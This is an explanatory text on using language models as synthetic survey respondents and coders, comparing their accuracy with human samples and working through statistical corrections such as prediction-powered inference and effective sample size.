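Suppose a company builds a digital twin of a survey respondent, and she approves it. If she checks and corrects every answer before it is counted, she has effectively taken the survey with a draft in front of her. She may accept a plausible draft too easily, but the result is still an observation with some measurement error. If she only tried the twin in the spring, found it convincing and let it answer surveys from then on, its answer about a scandal that broke that summer is a prediction of hers. Her consent allows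 the company to use her data, but it doesn't show what she thinks of the scandal.

AAPOR's definition makes no exception for approved digital twins, but it does allow a parent, guardian or other proxy to provide information for children and for people who cannot consent. A father who reports how worried his son is about AI is also partly guessing. The code therefore distinguishes between humans and machines, which is easier to enforce than a distinction between observation and prediction but does not quite match it.

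The distinction is even less clear for interview-based twins. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interview had asked directly, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. If someone mentioned in the interview that she goes to church every week, a model that reports this is doing something close to coding an open-ended answer. For the other half of the questions, the model must rely mostly on general knowledge about people like her.

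A sample of 900 people and 100 synthetic respondents is harder to classify. FiftyPlusOne excludes any mix of the two. AAPOR requires researchers to identify the synthetic cases, but its phrase "primary source" suggests that they could still call the study a survey.

Synthetic answers can distort the result for one group much more than the overall result. Suppose the researchers need 200 adults under 30, reach only 100, and generate the rest. If the percentage worried about job loss is 10 points too high among the synthetic young people, the national figure is wrong by only 1 point, but the figure for young adults is wrong by 5, because half of that group is synthetic. Weighting the 100 real answers instead would also rest on an assumption, but every answer for the group would come from a real person under 30.

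Classifying each published figure therefore makes more sense than classifying the study as a whole. The national figure in this example is mostly a survey result with a small model-based addition. The figure for young adults is half prediction, so the researchers should also publish the result from the 100 people alone.

### Why a margin of error misleads

A survey's margin of error shrinks as the sample grows because each extra person adds information about the public. An extra synthetic respondent adds only another output from the same model, so a margin of error calculated in the usual way describes, at best, how much the result would change if the researchers reran the model with new personas.

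Suppose that 50% of the public supports a policy, but the model's estimate would be 56% even with an unlimited number of personas, a bias of 6 points. The standard error for 500 respondents is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points, and the nominal margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.4 points. As with the coding errors earlier, the typical error combines the standard error with the bias, which gives √(2.2² + 6²), or 6.4 points.

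| Synthetic respondents | Nominal margin of error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | 6.0 points |

The 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 23% of the time with 500 synthetic respondents, and almost never with 50,000. The larger sample would make the interval a tenth as wide but leave the error almost unchanged.

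When Morris and colleagues raised the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the average error across their questions fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Yet large numbers are a selling point. The example on Aaru's website tests a grocery brand on 10,000 agents for each of three groups of shoppers. After the 2024 election, one of the company's founders described its forecasts as "within margin of error", a term that Silver Bulletin calls meaningless for a sample of AI agents.

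Margins of error can mislead in human polls too. Cook Political Report (2026) published one for a poll that came partly from volunteer panels, where the usual formula does not strictly apply. It explained that the figure was what a random sample of that size would have, and that readers expect some number. Even for a random sample, the margin leaves out error from bad wording and nonresponse. But it does describe one source of error in measuring the public, while a margin for synthetic respondents describes only the noise in a simulation. The model's average error on similar questions that people have also answered would be more informative.

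The difference grows when someone averages several polls. If five polls of 500 people have independent sampling errors of 2.2 points each, the sampling error of their average is 2.2 / √5, or about 1 point. The average of five synthetic polls that share a 6-point bias is still off by 6 points. FiftyPlusOne expects synthetic polls to share much of their error, because the models draw on similar text and often on the same earlier polls. It also warns of a feedback loop if synthetic results enter the polling record that developers use to build the next models.

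## How closely synthetic answers match human answers

Some comparisons of synthetic and human answers find close agreement and others find very little, partly because they measure different things. A model can match people on one measure, such as the national percentage, and fail on all the others.

### Six things that can match

In an invented example, six people rate from 1 to 5 how worried they are about AI and how strongly they support regulating it. A model then answers as a digital twin of each person.

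| Person | Age | Worry: person | Worry: twin | Support: person | Support: twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 30 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | Under 30 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| C | Under 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 30 or over | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 30 or over | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 30 or over | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The averages match exactly, but a study that reported only averages would miss several errors. The twins' worry scores are too narrowly spread, running only from 2 to 4, while the people's run from 1 to 5. The real under-30s are 2 points more worried than the older people, while their twins are slightly less worried than the older twins. People with higher worry scores support regulation more, but twins with higher worry scores support it less. Only two of the six twins' worry scores match those of the people they represent.

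The sixth kind of match is in the effects that experiments measure. Suppose researchers show half of their respondents a news story about a chatbot scandal, and average worry is 3.5 in that half and 3.0 in the other. If a model gives averages of 2.5 and 2.0, both are a point too low, but the model still reproduces the story's 0.5-point effect. A model that gives 3.0 for both halves matches the second average but shows no effect.

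The kind of match needed between synthetic and human answers depends on how the answers will be used. A pollster who wants one national figure can tolerate wrong individual answers as long as the errors cancel out. A sociologist who studies why some people fear AI needs the relations between answers to different questions to be right.

### Early tests and the problem of memory

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), the best-known early test, gave the language model GPT-3 written descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked it how each had voted. GPT-3's predictions matched the respondents' vote choices about 90% of the time. That was remarkable for a model of its generation, but vote choice is easy to predict because most Americans who identify with a party vote for it.

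In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt various personas and rate their warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the same American survey. However, the synthetic ratings varied less than the human ones, and often related differently to characteristics such as age and party. The same prompt also gave different results three months later.

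A more basic problem with tests on past surveys is that the results may be in the model's training data. Suppose a 2022 poll found that 62% of adults supported a law, and many newspapers reported it. If 61% of a model's personas now support the law, the model may have predicted how different kinds of people would judge it, or it may have reproduced the published figure. The test can't distinguish the two. This matters because researchers mostly want synthetic answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, for which there is no published figure to reproduce.

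Knowing how different groups usually vote is also a kind of memory, and it is a legitimate basis for prediction. Predictions made this way fail when opinion changes, as it did after the chatbot scandal in the earlier example.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* warns that earlier favourable results may reflect overlap with training data. *Plausible but Not Valid* checked for this by asking its models to complete the survey items from memory. The models recalled at most 4.7% of them word for word, and those that recalled more did not score better. This is some reassurance, although a model could know a questionnaire's typical results without being able to recite its questions. A stronger safeguard is to ask about something that has not happened yet.

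### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The Verasight study by Morris and colleagues shows how much accuracy depends on the question. They gave GPT-5.4 census-based personas with predicted politics and compared its answers on 16 questions with those from about 15,000 interviews with Verasight's own panel.

| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 points |
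| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| **All 16 questions** | **6.6 points** |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 points |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 points |
| The federal budget | 11.0 points |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

If the true figure is 50%, even a perfect survey of 1,000 people would miss it by about 1.3 points on average, by chance. The first two errors in the table are therefore close to those of a real poll, but the last is about ten times that average.

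Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to the first two questions, and pollsters have published thousands of results on those questions. The Venezuela question was about events that happened after the model was trained. A new survey is most useful for questions like this, because nobody already knows the answer.

The test favoured the model in one respect, because Verasight's panel supplied both the benchmark and the interviews that Morris and colleagues used to predict the personas' politics. Those interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 to buy, so this strong version of the method was not a cheap substitute for asking people.

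Synthetic answers were less accurate on questions outside politics. In an earlier Verasight test, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about subjects such as health care, education and technology, with an average error of 14.5 points per answer option. The team excluded questions that let people choose several answers because the results were even worse.

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published its own test, which used digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew does not sell surveys to companies, so the agreement between its results and Verasight's makes the finding more credible.

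### A forecast of 14 Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is the clearest test of whether models rely on memory of the results. Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive races five weeks before the November election and then left the forecasts unchanged, so no model could have read the results.

For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed description of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The researchers compared preliminary returns with these forecasts and with polling averages from the day the forecasts were fixed.

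| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These errors are measured on the margin between the two parties, which makes them look large compared with those in the previous test. If a candidate wins 52% to 48% after a forecast of 50% to 50%, each share is off by 2 points but the margin is off by 4. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is therefore about 4 points in each candidate's share.

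Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the lean. Without this bias, the error is 6.0 points (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 points (√(6.4² − 3.8²)) for the polls. So the personas were not much worse than the polls at telling strong Democratic states from weak ones. But nobody could have removed the lean before the election, because its size was not yet known.

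Polls also had trouble with this election, capturing its direction but generally understating the Democrats' advantage, according to *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026). The test covered only 14 races and the two methods differed by one correct call, which is too little to rank them firmly. It is evidence that synthetic respondents failed to beat polls in these races, but weaker evidence that they will always do worse.

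The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A persona's description gives little basis for predicting how these people will vote. Party affiliation is almost enough to predict a committed Republican's vote, but someone who leans towards neither party and did not vote in 2024 could vote for either. These voters can also move an election away from the previous result, so a model that relies on party and past votes will tend to miss a swing.

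The personas already reflected each state's 2024 result, so the forecasts do not show how much the language model contributed. Verasight describes elections as arguably the best case for the method, since voting closely follows party. In the same project, the team generated answers to several opinion questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that was still unpublished. Comparing those answers with the survey's results once they are published will extend the test from votes to opinions.

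### Spread and relations between questions

Synthetic answers usually vary less than human ones, and sometimes they don't vary at all. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared how people and simulated respondents answered a question about how often they take a break from digital devices. The human answers split 20%, 43%, 23%, 10% and 5% across five options, but every simulated respondent chose the same one. On questions that allowed several answers, the model almost never chose some options that more than 5% of people had picked.

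A model that always picks each persona's most likely answer will make this error even if it represents the personas well, as in the earlier example where 65% support became 100%.

*Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit of 37 language models, compared the models' answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance. The models received profiles of real respondents and filled in the same questionnaire. The researchers combined six measures of similarity, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions, into one score with a maximum of 1.

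| Source of the answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Statistical model without language | 0.82 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 |

The statistical model is a simple one called a Gaussian copula. It records how often people give each answer and how strongly the answers to different questions correlate, then draws random answers with the same pattern. No language model did better, even though the copula does not use the meaning of the questions.

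The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the copula learned from other employees' answers to the same 68 questions, which a researcher trying to avoid fieldwork would not have. The language models reached almost the same score from profiles alone, which is an achievement. But once real answers are available, the models seem to add little. Giving them some real sets of answers as examples did not close the gap with people.

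The synthetic answers matched human answers less closely in detail than the overall score suggests. Given one human and one synthetic questionnaire, a simple classifier would typically pick out the synthetic one about 99% of the time. Each synthetic respondent's answers also varied less from question to question than a real respondent's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 on the answer scale compared with 1.19.

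Synthetic answers can produce false findings when they misrepresent how answers to different questions are related. The researchers trained a statistical model on synthetic answers to predict one set of human scores from others. Its R² was −0.14, so guessing the average for everyone would have worked better. A model trained the same way on human answers had an R² of 0.28. The researchers also examined seven possible chains in which one attitude affects another through a third. The human data showed no significant effect in any of them, but the synthetic data showed a significant effect in four.

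Some of those four effects may be real but too small to detect among 263 people. The sample is also unusual, since 76% of the employees were women and they answered during the first weeks of Lithuania's 2020 lockdown. Even so, a researcher using the synthetic data alone would have reported effects that the human data do not support.

### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Two of the most recent tests appear to contradict each other on the size of differences between demographic groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another part of the Pew report, finds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate these differences and to make some answers nearly universal. In Verasight's Senate test, synthetic respondents usually got the direction of group differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 against a large voter poll, but made them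 too small.

Synthetic answers could exaggerate or understate differences between groups, depending on how researchers collect them. Suppose 60% of young adults and 40% of older adults support a policy, a gap of 20 points. If the model is given only each persona's age and returns the single most likely answer, every young persona says yes and every older one says no, a gap of 100 points. If the model instead reports probabilities, and these are too close to 50%, it might give 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points.

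Verasight's tests fit this pattern. Its first system asked GPT-4o-mini for single answers from personas based on 1,500 real respondents. According to Futurism, the system overstated Black Americans' disapproval of President Trump by about 15 points. On a question about zoning rules for housing, it exaggerated support for both sides, and almost no persona answered "don't know". The later systems asked for probabilities instead. In the June 2026 test, the model's estimates for Republicans and Democrats were too close to a 50/50 split, with average errors of 11.7 and 13.8 points respectively.

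Errors in a model's estimates for different groups can cancel out in the national figure. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy and the model gives 76% and 22%, its estimates are off by 14 and 12 percentage points. But if the two groups are the same size, the model's overall figure is 49%, only one point below the true 50%.

But asking for probabilities cannot be the whole explanation, because in the June test the model did not make Black voters, young people or graduates too evenly divided. A flaw in the personas may have affected the party groups in particular. Morris and colleagues predicted each persona's party, ideology and 2024 vote with separate statistical models. If each prediction is drawn independently, some personas will be Democrats who voted for Trump, who are rare among real people. A model that uses both facts will give middling answers for these personas,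 so differences between the parties will shrink while differences between age groups remain.

Single synthetic answers do not always exaggerate the differences between groups. In the Lithuanian audit, the researchers changed only one fact in a persona at a time. Turning an employee into a manager, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 between real people with different levels of education.

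Studies can also reach different conclusions from the same data because they use different measures. Suppose that men and women differ by 0.4 points on a scale in both human and synthetic data, but the standard deviation is 1.0 among people and 0.5 among synthetic respondents. A study that compares the gaps in points could correctly report that the model reproduced the difference, while one that divides each gap by its own standard deviation could correctly report that the model doubled it, from 0.4 to 0.8.

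The method of collecting answers is therefore probably part of the explanation, but no result here isolates its effect. A direct test would give one model the same personas and questions twice, asking once for single answers and once for probabilities. Until someone runs this test on a given system, its users can't adjust for its errors by assuming they go in a known direction.

### Predicting individual people

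Digital twins have produced the most encouraging results and some of the worst. One encouraging result comes from Park and colleagues, whose interview-based twins, according to *Twin-2K-500*, reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

That figure is the share of people's answers that the twins match, divided by the share that people themselves repeat when asked again. If the twins match 68% and people repeat 80%, the twins score 85%. Dividing is fair because no model can be expected to predict answers that people themselves change. But the ratio does not show how hard the task was. If 68% of people choose the most common answer to a typical question, a model that gives everyone that answer would also score 85%, without using any information about how people differ.

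Correlation is a better test of whether twins capture individual differences. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, using twins built from each person's answers to hundreds of questions. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, so a twin's answer typically accounted for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

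Kinzinger (2026) obtained much better results with twins built from German panel data. On answers held back from the model, the twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, or about 35% of the variation. These were the best results from several models and settings, so a researcher who picked one in advance might have done less well. Still, the correlation is far above 0.20 and shows that twins can capture a good deal of what distinguishes one person from another.

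Differences in the questions probably explain much of the contrast. Kinzinger's twins predicted answers from the same panel that supplied their data, so many of the missing answers may have been closely related to the known ones. Someone's satisfaction with their income, for instance, is a good guide to their satisfaction with life. The 19 studies asked about new subjects, which is closer to what a company would want from a twin. Kinzinger concludes that progress now depends mainly on the number of questions in the data, the choice of model and a few decisions about how to build the twin.

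Park and colleagues also reported that interview-based twins did comparably well at predicting the outcomes of replicated experiments. An experimental effect is an average over many people, so the twins can predict it correctly even when most of their predictions for individuals are poor.

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a summary of the published version of the 19 studies, describes several systematic errors in the twins' answers, which matter more than random errors would. The twins tended to answer like an average member of a group, such as an average woman, and were more accurate for people with high education and income. They also behaved more rationally than people and were more optimistic about human behaviour and technology. In the AI survey, that optimism would reduce the reported level of worry, and the better accuracy for educated people would be a differential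 error. The extra data did help modestly, since the twins' answers correlated more closely with people's answers than those of simple demographic personas did.

### Do critics test the wrong systems?

Companies that sell synthetic respondents object that critics build weak systems of their own and then generalise from them. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, for example, attributes the errors in Verasight's tests to personas based on demographics alone, and says StatSocial closes the gap by using hundreds of observed facts about each person's behaviour.

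The objection is valid for the earliest tests. Verasight's first study used short descriptions with demographics and party affiliation, and commercial systems may well have better data than an outside researcher can buy. Since companies rarely publish their full methods, a poor result from a home-made system cannot show that every commercial system is poor.

The objection that personas contain too little information is much weaker against later work. Morris and colleagues added ideology, past votes, personal finances and news sources, and their errors for racial, age and education groups were still mostly between 7 and 10 points. They estimate that a little over half of their overall error came from predicting the personas' politics and the rest from the language model. On that estimate, perfect information about the personas would still leave an average error of about 3 points. The 19 twin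 studies used far more data about each person, and StatSocial itself acknowledges that twins built from extensive individual data are only modestly good at predicting a single person's answers.

More information can make the results worse. In its second study, Verasight added voting records, an opinion on tariffs and a newer model. Its predictions of the vote for Congress improved, but its predictions of the president's approval became less accurate. Newer models did not reliably help either. In Verasight's first test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini.

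The companies' own evidence is encouraging but hard to judge. StatSocial reports that its average error was below 5 points in 19 of more than 40 surveys, or 48%. The company compares its accuracy with errors of 5 to 6 points for online panels of volunteers. This comparison is reasonable for market researchers who already use such panels, but it sets a low standard for measuring public opinion.

The British company Electric Twin's synthetic results have been compared with several human samples, which the polling firm Stack Data Strategy collected using the same quotas and weighting. CMOtech UK reports that the synthetic results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. But the human samples differed from one another by up to 20 points on voting intention. If one sample put a party at 25% and another at 45%, any synthetic result between them would fall within the range,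 even if it were 10 points from the true figure.

The same comparison also weakens the critics' case. If panels of real people can differ this much, some of the error in any test against a single panel may come from the panel rather than the synthetic answers. Studies that compare synthetic answers with an election result or a high-quality random sample avoid most of this problem.

Critics have commercial interests too. Verasight sells surveys of people, and Prolific, which has compared synthetic answers with those of 996 people, sells access to human participants. Both would lose business if simulated respondents became good enough to replace real ones. Verasight finalised its Senate forecasts before the election, which limits how much that interest could have shaped the result, but it also built the system that performed worse.

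Vendors could answer the objection by taking part in an independent test. Before fieldwork begins on its next survey, an independent survey organisation could send several companies the questions, which would cover subjects that have not been polled before. Each company would return predictions for the whole population and for agreed groups, and the organisation would publish all the predictions next to the human results, including the inaccurate ones.

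## Correcting AI output with a human sample

Researchers can use a biased model to help produce an unbiased result if they measure its error. They run the model on the full dataset, have people check a random sample of its output, and subtract the average error in that sample from the overall figure. This makes the reported percentage correct on average, although the mistakes in individual answers remain.

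Two teams published versions of this idea in 2023. Angelopoulos and colleagues called theirs prediction-powered inference. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning, mainly for texts coded by a language model. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that both methods belong to an older tradition in survey statistics of combining predictions with a random sample.

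### A worked correction

In the AI survey, suppose a model codes all 1,000 answers about people's biggest worry. The researchers pick 200 of them at random, and a person codes these without seeing the model's codes. Among the other 800 answers, the model puts 13.5% under loss of control. Among the 200 checked answers, the model's share is 14% and the person's is 10.5%, so the model is 3.5 points too high. Subtracting 3.5 from 13.5% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. As a formula,

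corrected estimate = A + (H − B)

where A is the model's share among the unchecked answers, B is its share among the checked answers, and H is the human share among the checked answers.

Because the 200 answers are a random selection, A and B estimate the same quantity, and subtracting one from the other cancels the model's bias. The correction does not require knowing the model's sensitivity or specificity. A poor model makes the corrected estimate less precise but does not bias it.

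If A and B cancel out on average, the researchers could report just H, the 10.5% from the human codes. The model is still useful because the 200 answers may, by chance, include unusually many from people who fear losing control. If they do, B will probably be higher than A. Here B is half a point higher, which suggests that the 200 slightly overrepresent this worry, so the correction lowers the human figure from 10.5% to 10%.

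### How much precision the model adds

The variance of the corrected estimate is

variance = V(Y − f) / n + V(f) / N

Here Y is the human code for an answer (1 for loss of control, 0 for anything else), f is the model's code for the same answer, and V is the variance across answers. There are n checked answers and N unchecked ones. The calculation below uses the same values that gave the 13.5% figure: a true share of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

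1. The model misses 1% of all answers (0.10 × 0.10) and wrongly adds 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05). So Y − f is 1 for 1% of answers, −1 for 4.5% and 0 for the rest. Its average is −0.035 and its variance is 0.055 − 0.035², or 0.0538.
2. The model uses the code for 13.5% of answers, so V(f) is 0.135 × 0.865, or 0.1168.
3. The variance of the estimate is 0.0538/200 + 0.1168/800, or 0.000415. The square root gives a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points.

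The 200 human codes alone have a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or 2.1 points, so adding the model's codes has hardly improved precision. The plain correction gives the model's codes too much weight. Many of the differences between A and B come from the model's false positives, which are unrelated to what people fear.

A later version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, therefore gives the model's contribution a weight, w:

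corrected estimate = H + w(A − B)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, derive the weight that makes the variance smallest:

w = C / (V(f) × (1 + n/N))

C is the covariance of the human and model codes. It equals the share of answers to which both the human and the model assign the code, minus the product of the shares to which each assigns it. In the example, C is 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.135, or 0.0765, so w is 0.0765 / (0.1168 × 1.25), or 0.524. At this weight the variance simplifies to (V(Y) − wC) / n, which is (0.09 − 0.524 × 0.0765) / 200, or 0.00025. The standard error falls to about 1.6 percentage points.

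To get the same precision from human codes alone, the researchers would need about 360 of them (0.09 / 0.00025). This number is called the effective sample size.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's codes for 800 answers | 13.5% | 1.2 points, plus a bias of 3.5 | Not meaningful |
| Human codes for 200 answers | 10.5% | 2.1 points | 200 |
| Plain correction | 10.0% | 2.0 points | About 217 |
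| Correction with a weight of 0.52 | 10.2% | 1.6 points | About 360 |

In a real survey, the researchers would not know the true error rates and would estimate the weight from the 200 checked answers.

In its simplest form, design-based supervised learning uses the plain correction but averages the model's codes over all the answers, including the checked ones. The model used the code for 136 of the 1,000 answers, or 13.6%, so the corrected estimate is 10.1%. This change alone reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points. The method also works for regressions, which estimate how an outcome is related to several characteristics at once. In tests on 18 text-coding tasks, Egami and colleagues found that the method had little bias and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

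Without a correction, confidence intervals can be badly wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's codes were 90% accurate. A regression that treated those codes as human codes was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

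The corrected estimate is less biased than the model's own figure but also less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 1.2. This helps explain why Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives but missed more real differences. For a survey of this size, having a person code all 1,000 answers would be better still, giving a standard error of about 0.9 points. The method is more useful when there are too many answers to read. With 20,000 answers and the same 200 human codes, the effective sample size would be about 450.

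### Mixing human and synthetic answers

The same formula works for synthetic respondents, but here the human sample has to answer the survey question itself. Suppose the researchers ask 200 randomly chosen adults whether they support compulsory safety tests for AI, and 60% say yes. A model predicts each adult's answer from their age, education and other details, and its predictions average 68%. Its predictions for 10,000 profiles from census records average 67%. The plain correction gives 67 + (60 − 68), or 59%.

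*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed this combination for social science. It treats people as the gold standard and the model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents free software that does the calculations for experiments.

So far the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues had 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and added 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. The same gain in a survey of 1,000 people would reduce the margin of error from 3.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

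Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three questions from American surveys. The questions covered how many calories people ate in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. For each question, they used 100 human answers and generated the rest with small language models, which they prompted or trained in four different ways.

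| Approach | Average error, by method | Average change in effective sample size, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers alone | 35% to 86% | Not meaningful |
| Plain correction | 7% to 19% | Loss of 32% to 43% |
| Correction with a tuned weight | 3% to 5% | Gain of 1% to 7% |

The errors are percentages of the true value. Some of the error that remains after correction is probably chance variation among the 100 people. The largest gain was 14%, on the calorie question. The plain correction was worse than ignoring the model, because the synthetic answers added more noise than information. The tuned weights on the synthetic answers averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates came almost entirely from the 100 people.

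Wei and Zhu ran a much broader test, using 83 questions from two large American surveys on opinions and health, along with more than three million census records for each survey. The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size for averages by less than 3%. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier survey answers did better, with gains of about 7% to 12%. The gains were usually smaller for regression results, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age and education.

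Wei and Zhu also give a simple formula that explains these results. If the number of predictions is very large and the weight is well chosen,

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

where R² is the square of the correlation between the predictions and the human answers. The table applies it to 200 human answers.

| Predictions | Correlation with human answers | 200 human answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
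| Codes for loss of control in the example | 0.75 | About 450 |
| Kinzinger's twins, built from German panel data | 0.59 | 307 |
| GPT-5 mini's predictions of Americans' ratings of their own health | 0.44 | 249 |
| Twins in the 19 preregistered studies | 0.20 | 208 |

Correction therefore adds much more to coding than to simulation. A model coding an answer can use the person's own words, while a model simulating one has to predict it from a profile. Better models should raise these correlations, but only up to a point. Hullman and colleagues note that people often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and that a person's view on one issue may say little about their view on another.

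One advantage of language models over ordinary statistical models is that they need no earlier answers to the question. On self-rated health, Wei and Zhu's statistical model needed about 1,000 human answers to train on before it matched GPT-5 mini. No such data would exist for a new question about a chatbot scandal.

Researchers who have some human answers can use them to fine-tune the model or to correct its output. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the calorie question between these two uses, and the error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. The same answer cannot serve both purposes, because a model will look more accurate on answers it has learned from, and the correction will then be too small. For the same reason, coded answers that researchers put in a prompt as examples cannot also be used for correction.

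### How many people a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a different approach that needs no human answers to the new question. They start with many older questions that both people and a model have answered. For each question, they calculate confidence intervals from the first 10 synthetic answers, the first 20 and so on. With more answers, the intervals narrow and more of them miss the human result. They choose the largest number of synthetic answers at which the intervals still miss no more often than they should. Adjusting this number for some extra width that the method builds into each interval gives the number of people the model is worth.

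On 385 opinion questions from Pew Research Center's panel, GPT-4o, the best of eight models, was as informative as a random sample of about 58 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a company that generates 10,000 answers with such a model should still report roughly that margin. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, each model was as informative as a sample of around 20 people or fewer. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better or worse.

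"Worth 58 people" is also an average over questions. The guarantee assumes that the new question is a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, and even then it doesn't apply to each question separately. Hou and Wang give an example in which the intervals are right 95% of the time on average, but 99% of the time for nine-tenths of the questions and 59% of the time for the rest. Questions about recent events are likely to be in the less reliable tenth, since models predict them poorly.

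### How the correction can fail

The correction depends on checking a random sample of the answers. Suppose the researchers want to find the model's mistakes quickly, so they check 100 of the 135 answers it coded as loss of control and 100 of the 865 it coded as something else. A person confirms 67 of the first group and finds one missed case in the second. The person has then coded 34% of these 200 answers as loss of control, and the model 50%. Subtracting the 16-point difference from the model's share of all the answers, 13.5%, gives −2.5%, which is impossible.

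The researchers can still use this sample because they know each answer's chance of selection. Applying the human results to each group separately gives 0.67 × 135 + 0.01 × 865 ≈ 99 answers, or 9.9% of the 1,000. Design-based supervised learning allows for unequal chances, so researchers can deliberately check more answers from a rare category. If they check whichever answers look odd, they don't know those chances and the method doesn't work.

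Mistakes in the human codes also carry over into the corrected estimate. If the coder files every mention of robots under loss of control, the estimate will match what that coder would have found by reading all the answers. Egami and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters most for ambiguous answers.

With synthetic answers, the human sample also has to represent the public. If 200 volunteers from a website are 10 points more worried about AI than other people, the corrected estimate will be about 10 points too high, and adding census profiles will not fix it. Hou and Wang show that researchers can adjust for an unrepresentative sample if they correctly model either who takes part or how people answer. However, the correction is then no longer guaranteed to work, because both models could be wrong.

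A mismatch between the human sample and the census profiles causes a less obvious error. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels out only when both of its averages describe the same population. Suppose the human sample includes only internet users, while a tenth of the census profiles describe people who don't use the internet. If the model predicts 70% support among internet users and 50% among the others, its averages are 70% for the human sample and 68% for the census profiles. The plain correction then lowers the human result by 2 points solely because of the model's predictions for people who were not surveyed.

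A correction also applies only to the figure it was calculated for. The model's estimate was 3.5 points too high for loss of control, but with the same error rates it would be only 0.4 points too high for job loss. After the model update described earlier, which raised the reported share for loss of control to 16.2%, subtracting the old 3.5 points would give 12.7% rather than 10%. Correcting an average doesn't change the individual answers in the data file, so a later comparison of men and women using that file would still contain the original errors.

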